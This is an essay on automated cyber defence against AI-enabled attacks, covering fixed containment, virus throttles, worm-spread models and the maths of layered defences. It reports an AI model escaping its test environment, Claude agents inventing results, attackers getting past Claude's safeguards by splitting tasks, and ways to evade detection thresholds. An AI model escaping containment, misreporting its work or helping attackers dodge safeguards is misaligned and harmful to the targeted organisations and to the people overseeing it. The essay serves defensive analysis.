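# How much intelligence an automated defence against AI-enabled attacks needs

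## What an automated defence does and what it now faces

A distributed automated defence is a set of programs, running on many machines and often in many organisations, that detect attacks on computer systems and act against them without waiting for a person. Familiar, modest versions include antivirus software that deletes an infected file and a mail filter that blocks a fraudulent sender for millions of users. These defences now face AI-enabled attacks, in which an AI system plans or carries out a substantial part of the work, with or without a person directing it. The extreme case is a rogue AI, an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers or users. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face came close to this. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts how a model escaped its test environment and broke into an outside network.

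A defence against AI-enabled attacks may need very little intelligence. Fixed containment is a response that people set in advance (isolate, block, slow, shut down) and that starts when an alarm condition is met. An adaptive defence plans, learns or reasons to change its response according to what the attacker does. It can handle more situations but is harder to predict.

### One intrusion, step by step

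Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) includes timed outlines of a break-in and a database theft by attackers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the break-in, the agent spent one to four hours scanning the target's machines, finding a server that outsiders could trick into sending requests on their behalf, and writing a program to exploit the flaw. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. The agent then gained a foothold inside and began listing internal services. In the database theft, the agent spent two to six hours logging in with stolen credentials, extracting password data, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the stolen data by value. Human review took five to twenty minutes.

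Now put an automated defence on the target's network. Its work falls into a cycle: observe, judge, act, recover.

The defence gets its observations from programs on individual machines and at the junctions between them, which record logins, connections, new accounts and large file transfers. The scan appears in these records as one source contacting a great many services. The stolen credentials also leave a trail, because the agent tries them on system after system to find out what they open.

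Judging those records is harder than collecting them. Administrators scan networks and employees log in from odd places, just as attackers do, so harmless activity will set off some false alarms. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all observed activity that is an attack. Suppose a company sees a million logins a day and ten of them belong to an intruder. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless logins will raise about 1,010 alarms, of which only ten are real.

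The defence can respond in gentler or harsher ways. Throttling limits how fast a machine, account or program may act, which would stretch the agent's scan from hours to weeks. Quarantine cuts a machine, account or program off from the rest of the network. Suspending the suspicious account is a reversible action, meaning an administrator can undo it quickly and easily, but wiping the server is not. To do any of this without waiting for a person's approval, such as when staff are asleep, the defence needs standing authority, which is permission given in advance to take named actions under named conditions.

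Recovery means removing the hidden account, changing every password the intruder may have copied, fixing the original flaw and reconnecting the quarantined machines. If the defence missed the break-in at the web server, it may still catch the stolen login or the download. This is layered defence, in which an attacker must pass several barriers or detectors one after another.

### A ladder of defensive intelligence

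Very simple and very sophisticated defences follow the same cycle, but they differ in what happens when the attacker does something the designers did not expect. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scripted defenders, planners, agents trained by trial and error, and agents built on large language models. Adding statistical detectors between scripts and planners gives five levels.

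A fixed script runs the same actions every time its condition holds. For example, a script can lock any account that touches a honeytoken, which is a fake password or file placed where no legitimate user would go. The script does no reasoning, so the defence depends on how well someone chose where to put the honeytoken. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends such tripwires against AI attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

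Statistical detectors measure how unusual something is instead of checking for an exact condition. One might learn how many requests each account normally makes and raise an alarm at a sudden burst. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that such bursts are among the signs the FBI tells organisations to watch for. The alarm can still trigger a scripted response. An attacker who slows to an ordinary pace may avoid detection.

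A defence with a planner keeps a model of the network that records which machines connect to each other, what each one is for, and which ones the intruder probably controls. It uses this model to work out a sequence of actions. If the intruder has taken over the web server and the customer database is two connections away, the planner might find one link to cut that protects the database and keeps the website running. It can produce a response that nobody wrote in advance, but errors in the model will lead to a wrong plan.

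Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without a hand-built plan. The agent defends a simulated network many times, receives a score, and learns to favour the actions that scored well. Researchers train and compare such agents using the CAGE Challenges, a standard set of benchmarks that run on a simulator called CybORG. Frydman and colleagues note that it is often hard to see why a trained agent acts as it does, and hard to move it to a network unlike the one it trained on.

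Language models have broad knowledge from their training text and can explain the actions they propose. AgentNIRS, one of the systems that Frydman and colleagues survey, uses a language model to turn intrusion alerts into firewall rules, which control what traffic may pass. The known hazard is that such a model can invent a threat or overlook a real one. A defender agent is any AI program that observes a network, chooses defensive actions and carries them out, whether it is a trained agent or a language-model agent.

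A higher rung is not automatically a better defence, because an engineer can read a script and know everything it will do. That is a considerable advantage in a program that can disconnect a hospital's computers.

The ladder does not show whether intelligence goes into a defence while people design it or operates while the defence runs. COHORT uses intelligence at design time. One language-model agent suggests a change to the network, another writes the device commands, and another criticises them. The system then replays the original attack on an emulated copy of the network and checks that ordinary connections still work. Over 1,782 attempts, 46.7 per cent of the changes both hindered the attack and preserved connectivity, compared with 10.7 per cent when a single agent did all the jobs. A change might be a firewall rule, and a person decides whether to install it. Once installed, the rule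 is as fixed as any other. Frydman and colleagues tested the changes only against a fixed attacker and excluded attackers who change their plans in response to the defence, so the success rate is little evidence of how well the changes would work against them.

### Drexler's active shields

The question is older than AI hacking. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler worried about molecular machines that could copy themselves and spread like bacteria. He proposed an automated defence made of similar machines, which would attack the dangerous ones roughly as white blood cells attack microbes. He called it an active shield, in contrast to a fixed wall.

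He said an active shield would have to withstand whatever an intelligent opponent could build with the technology of the time, whereas most engineered systems only have to survive nature and clumsy users. He proposed running both sides of the arms race on a laboratory scale to find the minimum defence that reliably wins. White blood cells do not reason, so the analogy leaves room for a shield whose intelligence lies mostly in its design. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the opponent can come up with an attack the designers never tried.

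### What attackers can do at the end of 2026

The intrusion described above belonged to a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before the AI exploited a flaw, used stolen credentials to move further, or took data out. Anthropic's full report gives no number for these decisions, but AI News puts them at four to six per campaign.

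The estimates come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic could see only the part of the operation that ran through Claude. Its investigators found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

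A year later, attackers no longer needed a state behind them to work this way. ARTEX, a free tool that appeared in July 2026, connects language models to standard hacking software. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how it breaks an objective into tasks and picks its next step from the results of earlier ones, whereas older tools run through a predefined scan. On November 13 the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had used it since at least August. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The tool makes a lot of noise on a network, but the FBI is concerned that defenders have too little time to coordinate a response.

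Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (October 1, 2026) also reports that attack timelines are shrinking. Help Net Security's summary, *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), says the typical delay between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack on it has fallen well below 24 hours. The first documented automated ransomware extortion occurred in July 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the strongest models can do by running them on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for attack practice. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts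 and completed 22 steps on average. By May, Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alerts. The scores therefore measure how often a model finishes when nothing interferes, not how often it would beat a defended network. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5 per cent chance of an alarm that ended the attack, an intruder would get through unnoticed about 19 per cent of the time, and a model with a score of 6 in 10 would succeed in about one attempt in nine. The 5 per cent is invented, and a model that expected alarms might work more quietly, but even a mediocre defence could lower the scores a lot.

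AISI's next result is harder to discount because the range was better protected and its designers had not built in a way to take it over. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that AISI's evaluators saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools.

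This time there was some automated defence, but it was not enough. Zero Energy ran endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks or flags malicious behaviour. The range had no security operations centre, the team that watches alerts and follows them up, and no incident response by people or AI. If there was a serious alert during the 15 hours, a rule that quarantined a machine on the first one would have had plenty of time to act. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test also favoured the defender in some ways, since a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the attack. Peter Haigh of the NCSC called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not show that a model could evade a capable operations team.

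### Equal capability or simple controls

Some conclude from this that fast, capable attackers need to be met by equally capable defenders. In TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a field CTO at the software company GitLab argues for agents that handle everything from identification to repair. Microsoft wants AI-based defence to match attackers' speed and scale, and Booz Allen, a consultancy, calls for defence at machine speed. All three companies sell products or services in this market, which is a reason to examine the argument closely.

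Much of the case for automated defence is about speed, which does not require intelligence. A fixed script is the fastest kind of automated defender. Three-hour intrusions strongly support giving machines standing authority to act, but only weakly support giving them the ability to reason. The better case for reasoning is that attackers now adapt. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* describes agents that change course when they meet resistance, sometimes within minutes. A rule that stops their first attempt may therefore fail to stop a later one.

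Substantial evidence from late 2026 supports the opposing view, that simple controls still decide whether most attacks succeed. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary of the NCSC's report of November 3, states that most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak credentials and deceiving people. According to the NCSC's guidance of November 24, ARTEX and similar tools mostly find default passwords and misconfigured systems, and the remedies it lists are mostly fixed measures such as rate limits, bot challenges and tripwires. Microsoft's security testers likewise write of identity systems, "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, 2026).

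The failures of AI-enabled attacks also suggest that a defence can stop many of them without reasoning. In the ARTEX cases that iAfrica lists, one group tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments, and investigators identified at least 162 as compromised, about 7 per cent. Another targeted more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. These are minimum counts, and nobody has published what stopped the other attempts, but it is unlikely that most of the targets had a reasoning defender.

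Some figures on this side carry less weight. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports an NCSC finding that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes. One of these, the exploitation of public-facing applications, can include both unchanged passwords and previously unknown flaws. Attackers also choose easy ways in, so if everyone fixed the basics, the remaining attacks would be more like Zero Energy, where a well-built network was still compromised.

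The NCSC partly holds both positions. It is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of defender agents, and expects AI to be the best answer eventually, but for now it tells organisations to put basic controls first. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, warns in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders who copy attackers' use of agents risk breaking their own systems. Zero Energy did not measure the combination that would best test the simple view, a hardened network whose alarms directly trigger automatic quarantine. AISI wrote in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

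## Containment that follows fixed rules

Whoever writes a containment rule has to decide which condition raises the alarm, what action follows, how far that action reaches, and how the machine or account returns to normal.

The theft of stored passwords is one attack that a fixed rule could contain. When a technician logs in to an employee's Windows computer remotely, the computer keeps a scrambled version of the technician's password, called a hash, in memory. An intruder who controls the computer can copy the hash, and many systems accept it in place of the password. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, recommends a fixed response to any attempt to copy the hashes, which employees almost never do by accident. The response is to quarantine the computer from both the internet and the office network, and to lock the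 accounts whose passwords it held. An administrator later cleans the computer, changes the passwords and reconnects it. Nearly all endpoint protection can already quarantine a computer, but many organisations send the alert to a person first.

Responses often fail because they cover too little of what the intruder can access. A security team may wipe the computer that raised the alert but leave the stolen password working, even though the intruder has already used it to log in elsewhere. Hutchins says organisations put off changing stolen passwords because the change can interrupt services that depend on them.

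Containment can be lifted gradually. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes products that check computers trying to join a private network and confine those without current updates to a restricted network. Account lock-outs often end automatically. A rule might block logins for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords, which hardly bothers a forgetful employee but limits a password-guessing program to 480 attempts a day.

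Network segmentation contains an intruder without having to detect the intrusion first. Administrators divide the network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs. Two employees' laptops rarely need to connect directly, so a firewall can permanently block those connections, which leaves an intruder on one laptop with no direct route to the other.

Decoys provide the cleanest alarm condition. A decoy account has no harmless logins apart from the occasional administrator's mistake, so it causes few false alarms. Decoys can also waste an attacker's time. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues describe LaBrea, a program that answered connection attempts to unused addresses and held the connections open, which kept part of the attacking program waiting. They add that an attacker could easily write a program that does not wait. The tactic may work better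 against AI agents, because every step costs the attacker money. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC expects honeytokens to use up an agent's time and its budget of attempts.

### The race between spread and removal

How quickly a rule has to act depends on how fast the attack spreads. The simplest case is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled worms with the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that already carry the worm, and let β be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start. Then

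d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

The factor (1 − *i*) accounts for the attempts that hit machines already carrying the worm. While *i* is small, the infection doubles about every 0.69/β hours. Growth is fastest when half the machines carry the worm, and then slows.

Containment adds a second term. Suppose the defence removes infected machines at a rate γ, so that each one stays active for 1/γ hours on average. Early in the outbreak,

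d*i*/d*t* ≈ (β − γ)*i*

The outbreak shrinks if γ is greater than β, which means that an infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other before the defence cuts it off.

Code Red, which infected about 359,000 machines on July 19, 2001, and Slammer, which infected at least 75,000 on January 25, 2003, had very different values of β. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes. Slammer's was about 8.5 seconds, according to the slides of *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. From a single infected machine, Code Red needed about 18.5 doublings to reach half the vulnerable machines and Slammer about 16.2. The equation then gives the defender these deadlines:

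| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| From the first infection to half the vulnerable machines | 11.4 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| From 1 per cent to half | 4.1 hours | 56 seconds |
| Average time to quarantine a machine must stay below | 53 minutes | 12 seconds |

In the real outbreak, Slammer soon filled the available bandwidth, which slowed its spread, so it probably reached the halfway point somewhat later. For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues fitted a rate of 1.8 new infections per machine per hour. That rate implies a doubling time of 23 minutes and leaves the defender about 7 hours instead of 11.

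In theory, people could have slowed Code Red by hand, but Slammer spread too fast for that. It infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began to filter its traffic within an hour, which relieved congested links but did nothing to limit the spread.

Slammer was also about as easy to block as a worm can be. It travelled in a single small packet to a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few essential services used. *Inside the Slammer Worm* points out that if it had used the port for web traffic, the filters could have done more harm than the worm. A defence against Slammer had to be fast and in place beforehand, but it did not have to be clever.

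### Containing a worm across the internet

*Internet Quarantine* calculated how fast an automatic response would have to be and how many networks would have to take part. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine probing ten random addresses a second. They called a defence completely effective if it kept the infection to 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours, with 95 per cent certainty.

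The study compared two fixed actions. Address blocking drops all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering drops any traffic containing a known fragment of the worm's code, called a signature. In an ideal network where every machine took part, address blocking worked if less than 20 minutes passed between detection and blocking. This limit follows from the containment condition. An infected machine that sends ten probes a second to random addresses, out of 4.3 billion, reaches one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines about once every 20 minutes, so a faster defence cuts off the average infected machine before it infects another.

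Content filtering allowed two hours to respond because one signature stops every copy of the worm at once, whereas with address blocking the defence must catch each newly infected machine separately.

Faster worms leave less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, defenders had to start blocking addresses within 3 minutes or filtering content within 18 minutes to hold the infection to 10 per cent. At 1,000 probes a second, they had to start content filtering within 2 minutes. Slammer averaged about 4,000 probes a second during its early growth.

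Getting enough networks to take part was the harder requirement. When customer networks in 75 per cent of the internet's component networks filtered the ordinary Code Red worm within two hours, it still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5 per cent, because those providers carry other networks' traffic as well as their own. But against a worm making 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not hold the infection below 18 per cent, however quickly they started. The filters covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest. More intelligent filters at the same providers would not have solved this, because they would not have covered those paths either.

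Content filtering also relies on every copy of the worm looking alike, a weakness that matters more now than in 2003. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that changed form for every victim could need a new signature each time, and filtering would then do no better than address blocking. An AI attacker that writes fresh code for each target could have this effect, which would cut the deadline from two hours to 20 minutes.

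### The virus throttle

A rule based on a machine's behaviour does not need a virus signature. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one contacts few new machines and mostly returns to those it has recently contacted. His virus throttle therefore limits how often a machine may connect to new ones.

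*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle, a program that keeps a list of the last five addresses a machine contacted. Connections to those addresses go through immediately, and any other connection joins a queue. Once a second, the program releases the connection at the front of the queue and replaces the oldest address on the list with the new one. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all further connections.

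At first the throttle only delays connections. A person who opens several websites in quick succession waits a second or two, and the queue empties by itself. A worm fills the queue almost at once. In tests, the throttle stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got through. A version for Slammer's type of traffic took 0.02 seconds and let nothing through. A test worm that made 20 connections a second ran for 5.4 seconds before the throttle stopped it, and five of its connections got through.

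The cut-off at 100 matters because it turns the throttle into a quarantine. Moore and colleagues objected that Williamson's original design, which only delayed connections, would slow a worm by up to a factor of ten but leave its growth exponential. In the equation, delay lowers β but leaves γ at zero, and adding the cut-off raises γ above zero.

Like the internet filters, the throttle needs wide participation. On a network of 16 machines without throttles, Nimda infected every machine in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three quarters, Nimda infected about half the machines in the same time and had not infected all of them after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, Nimda could not spread. A throttle stops a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering it, so an owner who installs one mainly protects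 other people.

There is less evidence on how the throttle affects harmless traffic. Twycross and Williamson found no legitimate traffic in their recordings that the throttle would have mistaken for a worm, but these were early results from their own company's network.

Still, this is a strong result for a program made of a short list, a queue and a counter. The throttle works because a fast worm has to contact many new machines, however its author writes the code. Twycross and Williamson argue that a virus can take endless forms, but only a few behaviours let it spread well. Nimda spread in at least five ways, including email and infected web pages, yet the throttle could stop its scanning without any information about the flaws Nimda exploited.

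### Hutchins on machine speed

Hutchins uses this history to argue that defenders do not need AI to fight AI. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. The Emotet malware, which had infected 1.6 million machines by 2021, stole victims' email and replied to their unanswered messages in their name. The ransomware worm WannaCry encrypted a few hundred thousand machines and spread to between 3 and 16 million, by the estimates he cites. Hutchins stopped the encryption by activating the worm's built-in kill switch, but the worm is still circulating. Language models are slow by comparison, since WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting.

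Hutchins thinks companies that advertise defence at "machine speed" are referring to the one stage of an intrusion that attackers still mostly carry out by hand, from the first foothold to control of the whole network. Attackers are getting faster at this stage. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to go from the foothold to reaching another machine or gaining a higher level of access, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. But the average had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT appeared, and Hutchins believes an ordinary script could automate most of this stage.

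His best argument is about how long defenders take to respond. After an alert, defenders have to check it, declare an incident, agree on a response and carry it out, which can take days. AI products mostly speed up the checking. If the repair work takes 30 minutes and the attacker needs 29, the attacker wins even if the checking takes a millisecond. A rule that quarantines the machine as soon as the alert comes in removes the whole delay without AI.

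Hutchins also thinks defender agents have the harder job. An attacking agent needs only one route to work and can easily tell whether it did. A defender agent has to find out where the intruder is and what they have taken, without breaking services people are using. He would rather make the theft useless beforehand. Windows can store password hashes in a protected area intruders cannot read, and administrators can give every machine a different local password so that one stolen hash does not open them all. AISI switched off a protection for stored credentials before the Zero Energy tests, so those tests provide little evidence of how well this approach works.

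Some of his evidence is out of date. He relied on Claude Mythos Preview's failures on AISI's undefended range, months before OpenAI's models solved the hardened range. He also called AI-automated attacks extremely rare, but the NCSC saw a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks from that same September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet.

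These developments weaken Hutchins's forecast more than his advice. The NCSC still finds familiar flaws and tools behind the attacks, and Microsoft says the six groups are speeding up work they already did. Hutchins wrote that if attackers adopted sophisticated AI on a large scale, he would expect AI-run security teams to fail as well.

### When the attacker finds another way

The argument from history does not cover an attacker that responds to being blocked. Slammer and WannaCry were fast, but they did the same thing at every machine, so one correctly placed block would have stopped every copy.

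Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* reports such a case from Microsoft's investigation of December 1, 2026. Attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a tool similar to ARTEX, to help them break into an internet provider. They were querying subscriber records seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected, and within 13 minutes had placed remote-control programs on three neighbouring servers. When the network blocked their direct outbound connections, they worked out what was wrong and set up a relay through another machine within minutes.

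Microsoft argues that nobody could have scripted this workaround in advance, which strongly suggests that AI helped direct the attack. This is plausible, but a script with a long enough list of fallback routes might also have found a workaround. Microsoft does not claim that the attack was fully autonomous.

The block failed because it closed one route and left the attackers in control of the machine. Quarantining the whole server would have left them no machine to reroute from. Defenders therefore have reason to take broader action against an adaptive attacker, and a fixed rule can do this as well as a reasoning defender can. For quarantine to work, the alarm would have had to come early. One technique Microsoft lists is a web application starting a command shell, a program for controlling the machine through typed instructions. Many web servers never do this in normal use, so a rule could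 quarantine such a server the first time it happens.

But the provider would lose a working server every time the rule was wrong. A defender agent that could tell which connections belonged to the intruder might cut only those. This precision is a better argument for intelligence than speed is. It would have been useful here because the attackers sent the stolen data out through webhook and notification services, which ordinary software uses to pass messages to other programs. A provider cannot simply block all such traffic the way sites blocked Slammer's port.

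### How AI attackers give themselves away

The same attack left what Microsoft calls a large behavioural footprint, because the attackers changed accounts, tools and routes after each failure and often duplicated their own work. Microsoft advises defenders to watch for rejected passwords and blocked connections that are quickly followed by another method while other parts of the attack continue. PYMNTS likewise finds "telltale bursts of activity" in recent reports by Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinct traces.

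A simple counter can detect many of these signs. For example, it might raise an alarm when one account fails in four different ways within two minutes, which a person at a keyboard would rarely do. Agents produce these bursts of failures because they find their way around an unfamiliar network by trial and error, and each attempt takes little effort.

Attackers can remove other signs more easily, for example by renaming a task. Microsoft saw similar task names and command patterns in seven more intrusions, though it has not confirmed that the same tool was behind them. The operator behind the attack on the internet provider has since replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX, so a signature for the old tool might miss the new one. But the new tool runs on the same infrastructure, so blocking its addresses would still work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm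 Infrawatch has tracked 8,105 machines running tools of this kind. Blocking their addresses would help until the operators moved to new ones.

Decoys have caught AI agents just by looking like services the agents wanted to use, without having to reason about the attacks. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a network of Amazon sensors, some of which imitated the online services through which programs use language models. Between October 3 and November 5, 2026, agents running ARTEX sent requests to these sensors. An agent has to tell its model what it is doing, so the requests contained records of the attackers' campaigns. In the largest campaign, the attackers were stealing access keys for AI models and using them to pay for the search for more keys.

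All of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. Quiet attacks are less likely to be reported, so noisy attacks may be less common among AI attackers than they are in the reports.

### Getting past a fixed rule

The simplest way to evade a fixed rule is to stay below its threshold. The lock-out rule above allows four wrong passwords in 15 minutes, so an attacker with a list of 10,000 accounts can try one common password on each without locking any of them. If the defender also counts failures by source address, the attacker can spread the attempts over many addresses. The virus throttle has the same weakness, since a worm that contacts one new machine per second never builds up a queue. With Code Red's 360,000 vulnerable machines, the logistic equation gives such a worm a doubling time of 2.3 hours, and it would reach half of them in about 42 hours.

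An attacker can also imitate normal use. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 about worms that spread slowly by hiding in ordinary traffic, and estimated that one could arguably take over more than ten million machines. AI attackers more often imitate normal use with real credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for secrets that applications use to log in to other systems. Agents then used the applications' legitimate access to act inside the victims' networks. Such an attack may involve no failed login or exploit that a rule could detect.

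*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case at Barracuda in which an intruder started with an unused cloud key and took over about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone noticed. A rule that looked for bursts of activity might well have missed this. A simpler rule that disables any key unused for 90 days could have prevented it, if the key had been idle that long.

Finally, an attacker can look for the trigger. If a service cuts off an account somewhere between 1 and 1,000 requests a minute, an attacker with some expendable accounts can find the exact limit in about ten tries by halving the range each time. Many defences are commercial products, so a well-funded attacker can buy one and do the search in private. An attacker who knows the trigger can also set it off to make the defence disconnect something important. Keeping useful information out of error messages, as the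 NCSC advises, makes probing harder. The throttle reveals little at first, because a delayed connection looks like a slow network. Decoys are the hardest to probe, because testing whether an account is a decoy sets off the alarm.

Agents are well suited to this kind of patient search, which is one reason to expect fixed thresholds to become less effective. But a threshold still limits how fast an attacker can move while staying under it. Suppose an agent needs to contact 2,000 machines to map a network. At one per second, this takes 33 minutes. A limit of one new machine every ten minutes, which might suit an office computer that uses the same few servers all day, would extend this to two weeks, long enough for anyone monitoring the network to notice.

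## How far layers of fixed defences can hold against attackers that learn

A patient attacker can get past almost any single rule, so most organisations stack several. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) works out how many layers a defender needs when the attackers are numerous, fast and able to learn. He considers AI agents that might each try something different, unlike the copies of a worm.

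Lohn concludes that a few more layers, or slightly better ones, can make up for an enormous increase in attacks. This is roughly right for his simpler models, but for attackers that learn, he uses a mathematical shortcut that makes 15 layers look far safer than they are.

### Barriers that each fail sometimes

Suppose an attack gets through one layer with probability *p*. If the layers fail independently, getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, so the attack gets through two layers with probability *p* × *p* and through *n* layers with probability *p*ⁿ. Its chance of failing is 1 − *p*ⁿ. The chance that *N* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ, which makes the chance of at least one breach

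*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

When *p*ⁿ is tiny, the chances of the separate attacks more or less add up, so *L* ≈ *Np*ⁿ. Turned round, this gives the number of attacks a defender can face at a chosen level of risk:

*N* ≈ *L*/*p*ⁿ

Lohn's example has ten weak layers, each failing 43 per cent of the time. One attack gets through all ten with probability 0.43¹⁰, or about one in 4,600. Five attacks have about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing at least one breach.

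Each extra layer lets the defender face about 2.3 times (1/0.43) as many attacks at the same risk. Going from 10 layers to 27 would therefore keep the risk at 0.1 per cent even if the number of attacks grew a millionfold, to five million.

The same arithmetic can work against the defender. If better AI raised an attack's chance of getting through each layer from 43 to 60 per cent, the risk with ten layers would rise 28-fold, as much as if there were 28 times as many attackers. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI brings more attacks or more skilful ones.

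### Layers that buy time

A layer can also be useful if the attacker always breaks it in the end, as long as breaking it takes time. Lohn calls this a delay strategy. Let τ be the time an attacker needs to break one layer, and let λ be the rate at which the defence detects an attacker at work. If detection takes half an hour on average, λ is two per hour. Divide τ into many short moments, in each of which the attacker very probably escapes notice. Multiplying all those probabilities together gives e^(−λτ), where e is about 2.718. For *n* layers, the chance of getting through undetected is

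e^(−λτ*n*)

This has the same form as *p*ⁿ, with e^(−λτ) in place of *p*, so extra layers are just as powerful here.

The most important quantity is λτ, the time an attacker needs per layer divided by the average time to detection. Suppose both times are 30 minutes, so λτ is 1, and the network has 20 layers. An attack then has about one chance in 485 million of getting through unnoticed. If attackers and defenders both become twice as fast, λτ stays at 1 and the odds for each attack do not change. If only the attackers become twice as fast, λτ falls to one half and the chance rises to one in 22,000.

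Raw speed still matters, because faster attackers can make more attempts in a year. But if both sides became a million times faster, 14 more layers would make up for the extra attempts. If only the attackers became twice as fast, the defender would need 20 more layers just to restore its odds of stopping a single attack.

A throttle therefore helps by lengthening τ, and an automatic quarantine helps because detection does little until a person or program removes the intruder. Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack, because programs already scan networks automatically and an attacker who sends a fraudulent email still has to wait for the victim to read it. His model treats λ and τ as separate quantities, but an attacker who slows down to stay under a threshold raises τ and lowers λ, and may benefit overall.

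### Attackers that keep their progress

In the models so far, an attacker who fails has to start again from the first layer. Lohn then considers attackers who remember how to get past every layer they have broken. He counts attempts instead of hours. Each attempt on a layer succeeds with probability *p*, and the defence detects the attacker with probability *d* per attempt. A broken layer stays broken for that attacker until the defence catches them.

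An attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt fails 19 times on average before the first success, since (1 − *p*)/*p* is 0.95/0.05. Getting through fifteen layers therefore involves an average of 285 failures. Lohn puts this average into the formula. If the chance of detecting each failure (*d*) is also 5 per cent, the chance of escaping detection 285 times in a row is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers (*N*_A in his notation), the risk that at least one of them gets through is 4.4 per cent.

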